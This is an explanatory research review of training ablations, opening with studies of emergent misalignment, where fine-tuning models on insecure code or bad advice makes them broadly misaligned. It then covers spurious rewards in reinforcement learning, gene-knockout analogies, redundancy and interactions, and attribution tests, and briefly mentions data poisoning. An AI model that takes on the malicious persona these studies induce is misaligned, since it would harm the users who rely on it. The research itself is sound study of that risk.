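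Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models on two control datasets, one with secure code and one with the same insecure code but with users requesting it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment on the standard questions.

The secure-code control shows that fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause the effect. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the control as secure code written in response to the same requests. The secure and insecure answers may still differ in other ways, such as length.

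The teaching control is tighter because the assistant's answers are identical, so differences in the code's length, quality or content can't explain the result. Dubiński and colleagues repeated this comparison twice with GPT-4.1, using three seeds per condition and slightly different sets of prompts. They also reworded the test questions to resemble the teaching requests.

| Training data and test questions | First repeat | Second repeat |
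|---|---|---|
| Insecure code with no reason given, standard questions | 57.7% | 35.8% |
| Same code requested for teaching, standard questions | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Insecure code with no reason given, classroom wording | 64.1% | 43.9% |
| Same code requested for teaching, classroom wording | 8.0% | 7.3% |

On the standard questions, results differ far more between conditions than between repeats, so the stated purpose of the request clearly matters for this model. But the results with the classroom wording show that the teaching data also caused misalignment, since models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording. The teaching request had mostly confined the misalignment to prompts that resembled the training data. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports a similar effect from a short system prompt about teaching a cybersecurity class.

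Betley and colleagues suggested that the teaching request gives the model an innocent explanation for the insecure code, so training doesn't push it towards malicious behaviour. But the request also makes insecure code easier to predict, so the loss on those answers may be lower, and training would then change the weights less.

Results from Dubiński and colleagues don't rule out this alternative. When they used insecure code that GPT-4.1 had written, which should be easier for it to predict, misalignment fell from 57.7% to 28.7%. The equivalent change with bad security advice raised misalignment from 56.3% to 76.8%. Comparing models after their weights had changed by similar amounts would test the alternative more directly.

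### Other differences in the data

Two datasets on the same topic can still differ in style, which can confound a comparison of the models trained on them. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched their lengths, the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again.

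The format of the training data also matters. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that misalignment fell by an average of 52.5% across the models and datasets tested when the training prompts changed format but kept the same content. A comparison between bad medical advice and insecure code could therefore reflect the difference between a conversation and a programming task as well as the difference in subject.

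In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) applied stricter controls to eight models and 13 harmful datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they trained a control model on the same prompts with harmless answers, using the same settings and seed. The controls showed almost no misalignment. The researchers also tested general abilities, because a weakened model may give bad answers through incompetence.

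The model with the largest increase in misalignment, Ministral-3-14B, also lost 6.7 points on the ability tests, so part of its increase may not be genuine misalignment. But Gemma-3-4B lost almost as much ability and became much less misaligned, so lost ability alone can't explain the pattern. Each combination of model and dataset used only one seed, and the reported error margins cover only variation from the choice of test questions.

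### What the data controls leave unknown

Data controls can identify what in the training examples causes misalignment, but not what changes inside the model. Training might strengthen an existing representation of a malicious character or teach the model many separate harmful habits. Both explanations fit the difference in behavior between the insecure-code and teaching conditions.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) investigated the mechanism by combining matched data with internal measurements. They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, such as health and law, and gave them correct or incorrect answers. Using three seeds per dataset, they found that training GPT-4o on incorrect answers in any subject made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not.

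They then looked for internal features that became more active after the harmful fine-tuning. One seemed to represent a toxic character. Adding it to the original model's activations caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed the misalignment. This is good evidence that the feature affects the finished models' behaviour, but it doesn't show that the feature is necessary for training to produce misalignment.

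Nadaf tested that in Qwen2.5-14B by identifying a small set of activation directions that distinguish reckless from cautious speakers and removing them throughout fine-tuning on harmful data. Misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0%, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. But the intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow harmful behaviour in the training data. That may be why broad misalignment didn't appear, so the result doesn't show that these directions cause the narrow behaviour to generalise.

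## Does the result hold in other models?

The same training ablation can have different effects in different models. Gene knockouts have a similar problem: the same knockout can kill many mice of one strain and few of another, because the effect of losing a gene depends on the animal's other genes. In the best-known example from training, a language model improved almost as much at mathematics when researchers rewarded its answers at random as when they rewarded the correct ones. Most other models gained little or nothing from random rewards.

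### The same knockout in different strains

A knockout's effect can vary between strains because other genes change how much the missing gene matters. It can also appear to vary because researchers mistake the effect of a neighbouring gene for that of the knockout.

Gerlai (2016), in *Gene Targeting Using Homologous Recombination in Embryonic Stem Cells*, explains how neighbouring genes cause trouble, a problem he first raised in 1996. For many years, researchers made most knockout mice in three steps:

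1. They disabled the gene in stem cells, which usually came from a strain called 129.
2. Mice of this strain are very passive and do badly on some learning tasks, so researchers crossed the mutants with another strain, usually C57BL/6.
3. They bred the offspring with each other. About a quarter of the next generation had two disabled copies of the gene.

Mice inherit DNA in long stretches, so a mouse that inherits the disabled gene usually also inherits the 129 strain's versions of nearby genes. Its normal littermates usually have the C57BL/6 versions. A difference in behaviour could therefore come from the knockout or from the nearby genes. Mixing strains also makes the mice more varied, which can hide a real effect.

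*Clustered Gene Expression Changes Flank Targeted Gene Loci in Knockout Mice* gives evidence that this happens. In several kinds of knockout mice, genes with altered activity were unusually common near the disabled gene, and the most likely explanation was DNA left over from the stem cells.

Researchers can reduce the problem by repeatedly crossing the mutants with one strain. *Comprehensive behavioral analysis of pituitary adenylate cyclase-activating polypeptide (PACAP) knockout mice* gives the expected share of DNA from that strain as 98.44% after six generations and 99.90% after ten. But these are averages for the whole genome. In each generation, researchers keep the mice with the mutation, so the original DNA close to it survives longer.

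Better breeding can remove the effect of neighbouring genes, but a result from one strain may still not hold in another. Many PACAP knockout mice die young on some genetic backgrounds, and a study that used only a hardier strain would miss this.

### Genes that only some yeast strains need

The standard laboratory strain of yeast, S288C, needs 1,105 of its roughly 6,000 genes to survive, even with plenty of food. *Transposon insertional mutagenesis of diverse yeast strains suggests coordinated gene essentiality polymorphisms* compares 16 strains. The researchers inserted pieces of DNA at millions of places in the genomes to find out which genes each strain could live without. They found 567 genes that were essential in some strains but not others. Two strains differed in 136 of these genes on average, with a range of 62 to 258.

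Estimates vary widely for how many of S288C's essential genes other strains can live without. The 16-strain comparison found 3.5%. It cites work by Parts and colleagues, who crossed S288C with ten other strains and found that 149 of 580 essential genes (26%) could become dispensable. *Protocol for mapping gene essentiality changes in yeast* describes a third survey, which found 39 such genes among about 800 (5%) in 18 natural strains.

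Part of the gap may come from incomplete removal. Parts and colleagues used altered genes that stop working at high temperatures, and a little remaining activity may have been enough for some strains. So an apparent difference between backgrounds can depend on how thoroughly researchers remove the gene.

### Rewarding answers at random

For a language model that receives further training, the starting model is the background. One common kind of further training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to each problem and gets a reward of 1 for each correct one and 0 for each wrong one. A popular algorithm, GRPO, then compares the answers within each group:

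advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) kept this procedure but changed what earned a reward. Its main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised for mathematics. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. The table shows its results after 300 training steps.

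| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | 78.5% |
| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 | 76.5% |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 | 73.5% |
| Nothing (each answer had a 50% chance of a reward) | 21.4 | 70.8% |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 | 63.2% |

Random rewards produced about three-quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B also improved with most of the rewards. But models from the Llama and OLMo families mostly stayed level or got worse with random rewards and with rewards for wrong answers. OLMo2-7B, which started at 9.0%, improved substantially only when it was rewarded for correct answers.

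### Did training strengthen an existing habit?

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65.0% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with random rewards, up to 95.6% of its answers contained code.

Shao and colleagues tested whether code caused the improvement by making each untrained model begin its answer with a promise to use Python.

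| Model | Answers with code before training | Normal score | Score when made to use Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.4% | 18.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 36.8% | 15.2% |

The same instruction helped the model that used code well and harmed the other three. Training that rewarded any answer containing Python likewise helped mainly the Qwen mathematics models.

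The researchers also tried withholding rewards from answers that contained Python. Rewarding boxed answers then no longer improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but rewarding wrong answers raised its MATH-500 score as much as before, so code is only part of the explanation. OLMo2-7B-SFT does worse when it uses code. Rewards for boxed and wrong answers had lowered its score, but with the restriction they raised it by 8.9 and 5.5 points, respectively.

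### Had the model already seen the test?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that Qwen's training data contained the test problems and that random rewards helped it recall the answers. They showed models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen completed none of the problems word for word and answered only 2% correctly.

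This is strong evidence that Qwen had memorised much of MATH-500, but it doesn't show that memory caused the gain. Wu and colleagues therefore trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards improved it steadily, while random rewards gave unstable results and no reliable gain. But these long calculations differ from MATH-500 in other ways besides being new. For example, they may leave less room for the model's other useful behaviours.

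In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of recall inside the model. As they trained Qwen on wrong answers, it became better at predicting the correct answers to MATH-500 but worse at predicting the full text. Llama and OLMo became worse at both. Yan and colleagues traced the effect in Qwen to layers 18 to 20, and could strengthen or weaken it by scaling certain neurons.

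However, for these internal tests they treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This definition assumes part of their conclusion, because a model could also start getting a question right by formatting its answers better.

Some of the gain may also reflect a poor starting score. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over its default prompt, without any training. Wu and colleagues likewise found that the model did much better without its official chat format, and that much of the apparent gain from training only brought it up to that level. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained to reason better should at least beat the original model prompted with a few worked examples.

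### Does the algorithm favour familiar answers?

Random rewards shouldn't favour correct answers, even if the model is usually right. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so if most of the rewarded answers are correct, most of the penalised ones are too. Any shift towards correct answers must therefore have another cause.

Shao and colleagues suggest clipping as the explanation. Clipping limits how far one update can change a token's probability. With the usual setting, GRPO stops pushing a probability up once it is 20% above its earlier value, but can still push it down. A token with a probability of 1% reaches this limit at 1.2%, while a token at 85% can never reach it, because the limit would be 102%. Clipping therefore holds back rare tokens more than common ones, which could strengthen the model's existing tendencies.

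When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, random rewards gave no reliable improvement in 650 steps, and results varied widely between seeds. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, they present clipping as the explanation for the gains from random rewards and write that such gains don't reflect genuine improvements in capability.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that its contribution to the updates was at least 17 times smaller than that of the rest.

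That calculation is weaker evidence than it looks because it compares only sizes. Under random rewards, the larger part pushes in random directions and tends to cancel out, so a small push that always goes the same way could still matter. The training runs are better evidence, but they conflict with those of Shao and colleagues, and both teams saw large differences between runs.

Chen and colleagues also reject contamination as the explanation. A version of Llama trained on a stronger model's answers improved with random rewards, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may have been trained on the test questions, did not improve as much. But they note that the original Llama and the stronger model both showed signs of contamination on MATH-500, so the result for this Llama doesn't rule out contamination.

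Chen and colleagues propose instead that random rewards do less harm to models that are usually right. If *c* of *G* answers are correct, random rewards reduce the total advantage that correct answers should receive by an expected c(G − c)/G. For 16 answers, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. It is also 1.75 when only 2 are correct, so the formula alone doesn't explain why weak models fail to improve. They add that in stronger models, less of the loss comes from rewarding wrong answers.

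### One model at different stages

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested the influence of the starting model more directly by using checkpoints from a single model, OLMo-2-7B. They gave each checkpoint the same kind of reinforcement learning on newly generated arithmetic problems:

| Checkpoint | Average gain with correct rewards | Average gain with random rewards |
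|---|---|---|
| Early, after 34 billion tokens | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| End of pre-training, after 3.9 trillion tokens | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |

Random rewards worked better once the next stage, mid-training, had begun. This stage uses selected, high-quality text and material aimed at particular tasks. After 5 billion tokens of it, random rewards raised accuracy from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points. Four of the eight runs produced most of this gain, ending between 59.0% and 77.5%. The effect was erratic across 12 mid-training checkpoints, with average changes ranging from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10 points.

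Later checkpoints also write better answers, which could by itself make random rewards less harmful. To rule this out, Mao and colleagues trained the end-of-pre-training and mid-training checkpoints on identical sets of answers with identical random rewards, 16 times each. When trained on the earlier checkpoint's answers, the earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. When trained on the later checkpoint's answers, they gained 2.9 and 13.7. The starting weights therefore affected the result even when the answers and rewards were the same.

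In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the mathematics problems with random tokens. A mid-training checkpoint that started at 20.5% reached 68.5% in its best run when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a problem step by step. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Since the training prompts contained no problems to solve, training had probably brought out a way of answering that the model could already use. They acknowledge that this could be as shallow as more reliable word choice.

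By late 2026, researchers still disagreed about the cause. Memorised answers probably explain some of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, but not OLMo's gains on new problems. Experiments on the role of clipping conflict. Chen and colleagues also cite Oertell and colleagues, who attribute the reported gains to details of the algorithm and evaluation and found that random rewards could make reasoning worse. The evidence that the starting model matters is much stronger than the evidence for any one mechanism.

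### What replacing the reward measured

Replacing correct rewards with random ones is a training ablation that removes information about which answers are right. Its effect is the gain with random rewards minus the gain with correct ones:

| Starting model | Effect of removing the information |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.4 − 29.1 = −7.7 points |
| OLMo-2-7B, early | 0.5 − 0.4 = +0.1 points |
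| OLMo-2-7B, end of pre-training | 4.3 − 79.5 = −75.2 points |

The Qwen and OLMo figures come from different tests, so their exact sizes aren't comparable, but they support very different conclusions. Someone who studied only Qwen would conclude that knowing the right answers adds little, but at the end of OLMo's pre-training, knowing them accounts for almost the whole improvement.

The result for the early OLMo checkpoint is close to zero for another reason. Neither kind of reward improved its score, so there was no improvement to lose when the information was removed. Comparing only the two trained models would not show this, so researchers also need the score before training.

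The effect of these changes depends on the starting model. Averaging over seeds gives a more precise estimate for one starting model, but it doesn't show what would happen in another. The conference summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including meaningless rewards as a control.

### Larger and smaller models

Results can also change with model size. Shao and colleagues repeated their experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which was pre-trained on the same text as the 7-billion-parameter version. The other rewards still produced clear gains within 50 steps, but random rewards took more than 100. On AMC, a set of competition problems, random rewards added only 4.9 points. Shao and colleagues suggest that larger models retain more knowledge from pre-training that such rewards can bring out.

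The smaller model also had the useful habit of writing code, which it did in 53.6% of its answers. Making it use Python raised its score from 36.2% to 60.4%, a larger improvement than in the bigger model. Having this habit is therefore not enough for random rewards to work well.

Size is also hard to separate from ability. When Chen and colleagues used harder training problems, random rewards no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but did help the larger QwQ-32B. They also helped the 8-billion-parameter Llama that had learned from a stronger model, so a model's ability on the training problems may matter more than its size.

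Other training ablations differ in how well their results hold in larger models. HAPAX training showed the same general pattern in a larger model, but the best optimisers lost most of their speed advantage over AdamW as models grew. An experiment at a single size could not have shown which result would hold, so researchers who want to apply a result to larger models need to measure it at several sizes.

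## How can mechanisms that back each other up be found?

If two parts can each do the same job, removing either one changes little, so researchers who remove one part at a time will conclude that neither matters. Removing both at once shows that the job needs at least one of them. Geneticists have done this for most pairs of yeast genes. The same problem arises when researchers remove a network's components, pixels from its input images or examples from its training data one at a time.

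### Pairs of yeast genes

Only about 20% of yeast genes are essential in standard laboratory conditions. Some of the others have backups. For example, *Histone Chaperone Paralogs Have Redundant, Cooperative, and Divergent Functions in Yeast* notes that yeast can live without either of the related genes *FPR3* and *FPR4* but grows poorly when both are missing. Geneticists call a pair of genes synthetic lethal when each single mutant survives but the double mutant dies.

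Yeast has about 6,000 genes, which form about 18 million possible pairs. In *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function* (2016), Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues used automated crosses to make more than 23 million double mutants, testing some pairs more than once. They found about 550,000 negative interactions, in which the double mutant grew worse than expected from the two single mutants, and about 350,000 positive ones, in which it grew better than expected.

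The average gene interacted negatively with about 100 others, or 2% of the genes it was tested with, so a pair chosen at random will usually show no negative interaction. Negative interactions were more common between genes with related functions. Researchers who can't test every pair can therefore start with parts that seem to do similar things.

A negative interaction doesn't always mean one gene backs up the other. Costanzo and colleagues couldn't delete essential genes, so they used mutations that only weakened them. Among pairs of genes whose proteins belong to the same essential complex, 63% had a negative interaction. Proteins in a complex usually work together rather than replace each other, but a cell that can tolerate one weakened protein may not tolerate two. The case for a backup is stronger when completely removing either part alone does little harm.

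Testing pairs can also miss a backup. *Epigenetic gene regulation is controlled by distinct regulatory complexes utilizing specialized paralogs* describes three related plant genes. Plants missing any two look normal in standard conditions, but plants missing all three are severely dwarfed and usually die early. Searching for such cases in yeast would mean testing about 36 billion sets of three genes.

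Removing both parts doesn't show whether the backup was already doing the job before the first part disappeared. El-Brolosy and Stainier give the example of the three mouse *Cyclin D* genes, which help cells divide. Mice without one of them have minimal defects. When researchers remove two, the third becomes more active, and the mice have minor defects only in tissues where this doesn't happen. The third gene covers for the others at least partly by changing in response to their loss, which is compensation as well as redundancy. For a retrained network, researchers can check whether the substitute was already doing the same job in the baseline model.

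### Calculating an interaction

Suppose researchers train a network with two parts, A and B, and then train new networks without one or both of them:

| Parts included | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A and B | 90% |
| B only | 89% |
| A only | 88% |
| Neither | 40% |

Removing A costs 1 point and removing B costs 2. If these effects simply added up, removing both would cost 3 points and leave 87%. The actual accuracy is 47 points lower:

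Interaction = 40 − 89 − 88 + 90 = −47

Together, the parts are worth 50 points, but single removals credit them with only 3. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the credit differently. It averages what each part adds over every order in which researchers could add the parts. Adding A first raises accuracy from 40% to 88%, and adding it after B raises accuracy from 89% to 90%:

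Credit for A = (48 + 1) ÷ 2 = 24.5

Credit for B = (49 + 2) ÷ 2 = 25.5

These values add up to the full 50 points, but researchers can't detect the redundancy from them alone, because two parts that did separate jobs worth 24.5 and 25.5 points would get the same credit. Researchers also need to measure the interaction between the parts to tell these cases apart.

The size of an interaction depends on how researchers calculate the expected result. Geneticists often multiply the single effects instead of adding them, as *SCS3 and YFT2 Link Transcription of Phospholipid Biosynthetic Genes to ER Stress* does. In the example, the network keeps 89/90 of its accuracy without A and 88/90 without B, so multiplying gives an expected accuracy without both of 90% × 89/90 × 88/90, or about 87%. Adding gives nearly the same result here because the single effects are small.

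Additive and multiplicative predictions of a joint effect can disagree when the individual effects are large. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 50% without A, to 45% without B and to 20% without either. Adding the losses predicts 5%, so the interaction (observed minus predicted accuracy) is +15 points. Multiplying the fractions of accuracy that remain predicts 25%, so the interaction is −5 points. Formulas for interactions among three genes can disagree in a similar way. *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis* (2025) compares two of them on the same yeast data and finds that one gives a network of redundant genes almost 25% larger than the other.

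Measuring effects by accuracy can also show an interaction between parts that don't affect each other. In Khemais's simplified network, removing either of the two components leaves the answer unchanged, while removing both leaves a score of zero and no answer. The effects on the score add up exactly, so the interaction appears only in accuracy. Calculating the interaction from the score as well would show that neither component does more when the other is missing.

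Measuring an interaction also takes more training runs than comparing two conditions. With a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds and three seeds per condition, the standard error is 2.3 points for an interaction and 1.6 for a difference between two conditions. To measure both with the same precision, researchers need twice as many seeds per condition for the interaction, and it has four conditions instead of two, so it takes four times as many runs.

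An interaction of −47 would be obvious even with few seeds. But if networks trained without A and B learned a third solution, the interaction would be close to zero, even though A and B back each other up in the baseline model. Removing both from the baseline model after training could reveal the backup relationship, unless self-repair hid the drop in performance.

### When the test is too narrow

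A removal can also look harmless because the test doesn't require the missing part. Most yeast gene deletions have no obvious effect when the yeast grows in a rich medium. In 2008, geneticists reported growing deletion strains in 1,144 experiments with different chemicals and other stresses, and 97% of the deletions measurably affected growth in at least one.

*mSphere of Influence* quotes a geneticists' saying that fits this result, "You get what you screen for." Costanzo and colleagues draw a similar lesson from about 1,000 genes that showed few interactions. They expect some of these genes to show more interactions under other conditions.

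Training ablations can look harmless for the same reason. For example, testing the HAPAX model only on non-copying tasks would not have revealed the damage to copying.

More tests also produce more false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of showing an effect that isn't there, 100 tests of a removal that had no effect will produce about five false alarms. Researchers can limit this by deciding in advance which tests should depend on the removed part, or by repeating any surprising result with new seeds.

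### Removing pixels and retraining

Pixels in a photograph also back each other up, which complicates a well-known use of retraining. Feature attribution methods score each pixel by how much it contributed to a classifier's answer. The simplest method uses the gradient, which measures how much the classifier's output would change if the pixel changed slightly. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of images running from black to the original, then multiplies the average by the pixel's difference from black.

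Researchers often test these scores by blanking out the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how far accuracy falls. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that accuracy might fall simply because the altered images look unlike the training images. They proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Rank the pixels in every training and test image with an attribution method.
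2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, at several levels from 10% to 90%.
3. Train new classifiers from scratch on the altered training images and test them on the altered test images.

If a ranking has found the informative pixels, accuracy should fall steeply when networks are trained on images without them. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ranking methods on three sets of images. They created 540 altered datasets, including some that kept the highest-ranked pixels instead of removing them, and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700.

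Their results on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, show why retraining matters:

| Images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 76.68% |
| 90% of pixels removed at random, no retraining | 0.5% |
| 90% of pixels removed at random, after retraining | 63.53% |

The original network was almost useless on the altered images, although a tenth of the pixels still held most of the information needed to classify them.

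Removing the pixels ranked highest by three common attribution methods, including simple gradients and integrated gradients, reduced accuracy less than removing random pixels, at every level of removal and on all three sets of images. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the scores from 15 noisy copies of each image, did much better than random choice.

### What ROAR rewards

A small drop in accuracy doesn't show that the removed pixels were unimportant to the original network, because other pixels may carry the same information. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until a whole set of redundant features is gone, which is one reason they test several levels of removal.

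Neighbouring pixels are often nearly interchangeable. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, report a correlation of 0.89 between adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10. If an attribution method marks scattered pixels for removal, their neighbours remain and can replace them, but marking a whole region removes the neighbours too.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed 90% of the pixels from photographs of birds, either at random points or in one randomly placed rectangle. After retraining, accuracy was 62% with the scattered pixels removed and 5% with the rectangle removed. Neither way of choosing pixels used information about a trained network.

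They then blurred the attribution maps, which can't add information about the network. Blurring improved the ROAR score, averaged over five trials, in 76 of 81 comparisons. A good score may therefore show only that a method marks pixels close together. This may explain some of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that these methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels that were more spread out.

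Removing pixels can also add information, because the gaps may trace the outline of an object. Rong and colleagues trained networks to classify CIFAR-10 images using only the positions of the removed pixels. Accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for the full images. To hide the gaps, they replaced each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, plus a little noise.

When the gaps were filled this way, attribution methods ranked in much the same order with or without retraining. Rong and colleagues therefore left out the retraining, which reduced the running time to less than 1% of ROAR's. Their test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), solves much of the outline problem but still favours pixels that are close together. When Song and colleagues blurred the attribution maps, ROAD scores improved in 78 of 81 comparisons.

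Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, identify another problem. Some pixels get negative scores because they count as evidence for a different class. ROAR leaves these pixels in the image, and a retrained network can learn to use them. Cai and colleagues recommend keeping only the highest-ranked pixels, which tests whether they are enough to classify the image.

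This change also helps reveal redundancy. In the example of parts A and B, each part looks unimportant when only that part is removed. But keeping only A gives 88% and keeping only B gives 89%, compared with 40% for neither, so each part is enough without the other.

Integrated gradients did best when Cai and colleagues used this approach on three small sets of images. They treat this as a sign that the test works, because theory favours integrated gradients. But a test chosen for agreeing with theory can't provide independent support for that theory. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the highest-ranked pixels and found that this distinguished poorly between methods.

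Cai and colleagues' fastest version retrains only the network's final layer, with 10% of the training images and 10% of the usual epochs. It is 100 times faster than full retraining. The retrained network also stays closer to the original, because the earlier layers can't learn to use pixels they previously ignored. Full retraining measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, so a ROAR score is better evidence about the images than about how the original network used them.

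### Which training examples mattered?

Researchers can use the same approach to find out which training examples gave a model some ability. The simplest method is to leave out one example, train again and compare the results. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so testing each once takes 50,001 training runs, including the baseline.

One run per image is rarely enough, because a single image usually has a tiny effect. Suppose leaving out an image lowers accuracy by 0.01 points and accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Detecting the effect reliably would take about 6,300 runs with the image and another 6,300 without it.

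Leaving out one example at a time also misses the effect of duplicates. If ten documents state the same fact and a model needs only one of them to learn it, removing any one document has no effect. Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou proposed in 2019, solves this by averaging an example's contribution over every possible order of adding the examples. Each of the ten documents then gets a tenth of the credit.

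An exact calculation requires training a model on every possible subset of the data, which means about 10³⁰ models for only 100 examples. Ghorbani and Zou instead add examples one at a time in randomly sampled orders, stopping when further examples barely change the score. Even this takes too many training runs for a large network.

Datamodels use each run to learn about many examples at once. Researchers train models on random subsets of the data, then fit a formula that predicts a model's output from the examples it saw:

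Predicted output = constant + sum of the weights of the included examples

Ilyas and colleagues trained hundreds of thousands of CIFAR-10 classifiers for their 2022 work on this method. That takes a lot of compute, but the same models provide estimates for every training image and every test image.

The formula has no terms for interactions, so its weights depend on the size of the subsets. In the example of ten documents, adding one document helps only if the other nine are missing:

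| Method | Average effect credited to each document, as a share of the fact's full effect |
|---|---|
| Leaving out one document | 0% |
| Shapley value | 10% |
| Datamodel, each document included half the time | 0.2% |
| Datamodel, each document included a tenth of the time | 39% |

Smaller subsets make large groups of duplicates easier to find, but a model trained on a tenth of the data may learn differently from one trained on all of it.

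Newer methods replace most of the retraining with calculations. TRAK (2023) estimates the influence of training examples from the gradients of a small number of trained models. MAGIC (2025) follows one training run and calculates how the result would change if each example counted slightly more or less. Such estimates take much less computation, but they can also miss duplicates, because a slight change to one of the ten documents would have little effect.

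Training examples can also strengthen one another's effects. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned data with little effect alone can have a larger effect once researchers add clean, contrasting data.

### Reducing the number of retrainings

Testing every combination of *n* parts takes 2ⁿ models, which quickly becomes impractical. The table includes the baseline and assumes one seed per condition:

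| Combinations tested | 5 parts | 10 parts | 20 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single removals | 6 | 11 | 21 |
| Single and double removals | 16 | 56 | 211 |
| Up to three parts removed | 26 | 176 | 1,351 |
| Every combination | 32 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

A fractional factorial design tests a balanced selection of the combinations. With five parts, researchers can train only the 16 models that lack zero, two or four of them. Each part is present in eight of these models and absent from the other eight, so all 16 runs help to measure its average effect. The standard error is about a third of the standard error from comparing two single runs.

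These 16 models are also enough to estimate the interaction between every pair of parts, provided that larger groups don't interact. The three plant genes would break that assumption. The design is also a poor choice if one part is essential for training, because half the models would fail and reveal little about the other parts.

When researchers suspect that certain parts back each other up, they can remove the whole group first. If the new model loses the ability, they can restore one part at a time to see which are enough to bring it back. For ten suspected backups, this takes 12 models, including the baseline, instead of the 1,024 needed to test every combination. In the plant example, removing all three genes would reveal the damage, and restoring any one of them would largely prevent it.

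Removing many parts at once can harm a network even if those parts don't back each other up, so researchers also need a control model with an equally large group of unrelated parts removed. To choose which parts to test together, they can look for parts that behave similarly or that contribute more when another part is missing, as the backup name mover heads do in GPT-2 Small.

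## Which other methods supply what retraining cannot?

A training ablation compares models at the end of training. It doesn't show when a mechanism formed, what it needed in order to form, or which parts of the finished model implement it. To find out, researchers can examine the model during training, change the training partway through, or combine retraining with post-hoc ablation.

### Following a mechanism through training

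The method that needs the least compute is checkpoint tracking, in which researchers repeat the same measurements on every saved copy of a model. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) uses it to study a period when Pythia models get worse at one task while improving in general. The task is the name test used on GPT-2 Small, in which the model should end a sentence about Mary and John with "Mary" rather than "John", which appears twice.

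Early in training, the 160-million-parameter model chose between the two names with about chance accuracy. By step 2,000 its accuracy had fallen to 31.7%, but later it was almost always right. Its loss on ordinary text fell steadily over the same period, so the loss curve did not show the dip. Nine other runs, which varied the seed, the data order or the starting weights, also dipped below chance.

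Dahiya and Blondin identified the head that most lowered the repeated name's score in the finished model, then traced it through earlier checkpoints. At step 2,000, the head gave the second "John" less than 1% of its attention. By step 3,000, as accuracy began to recover, it gave 85%.

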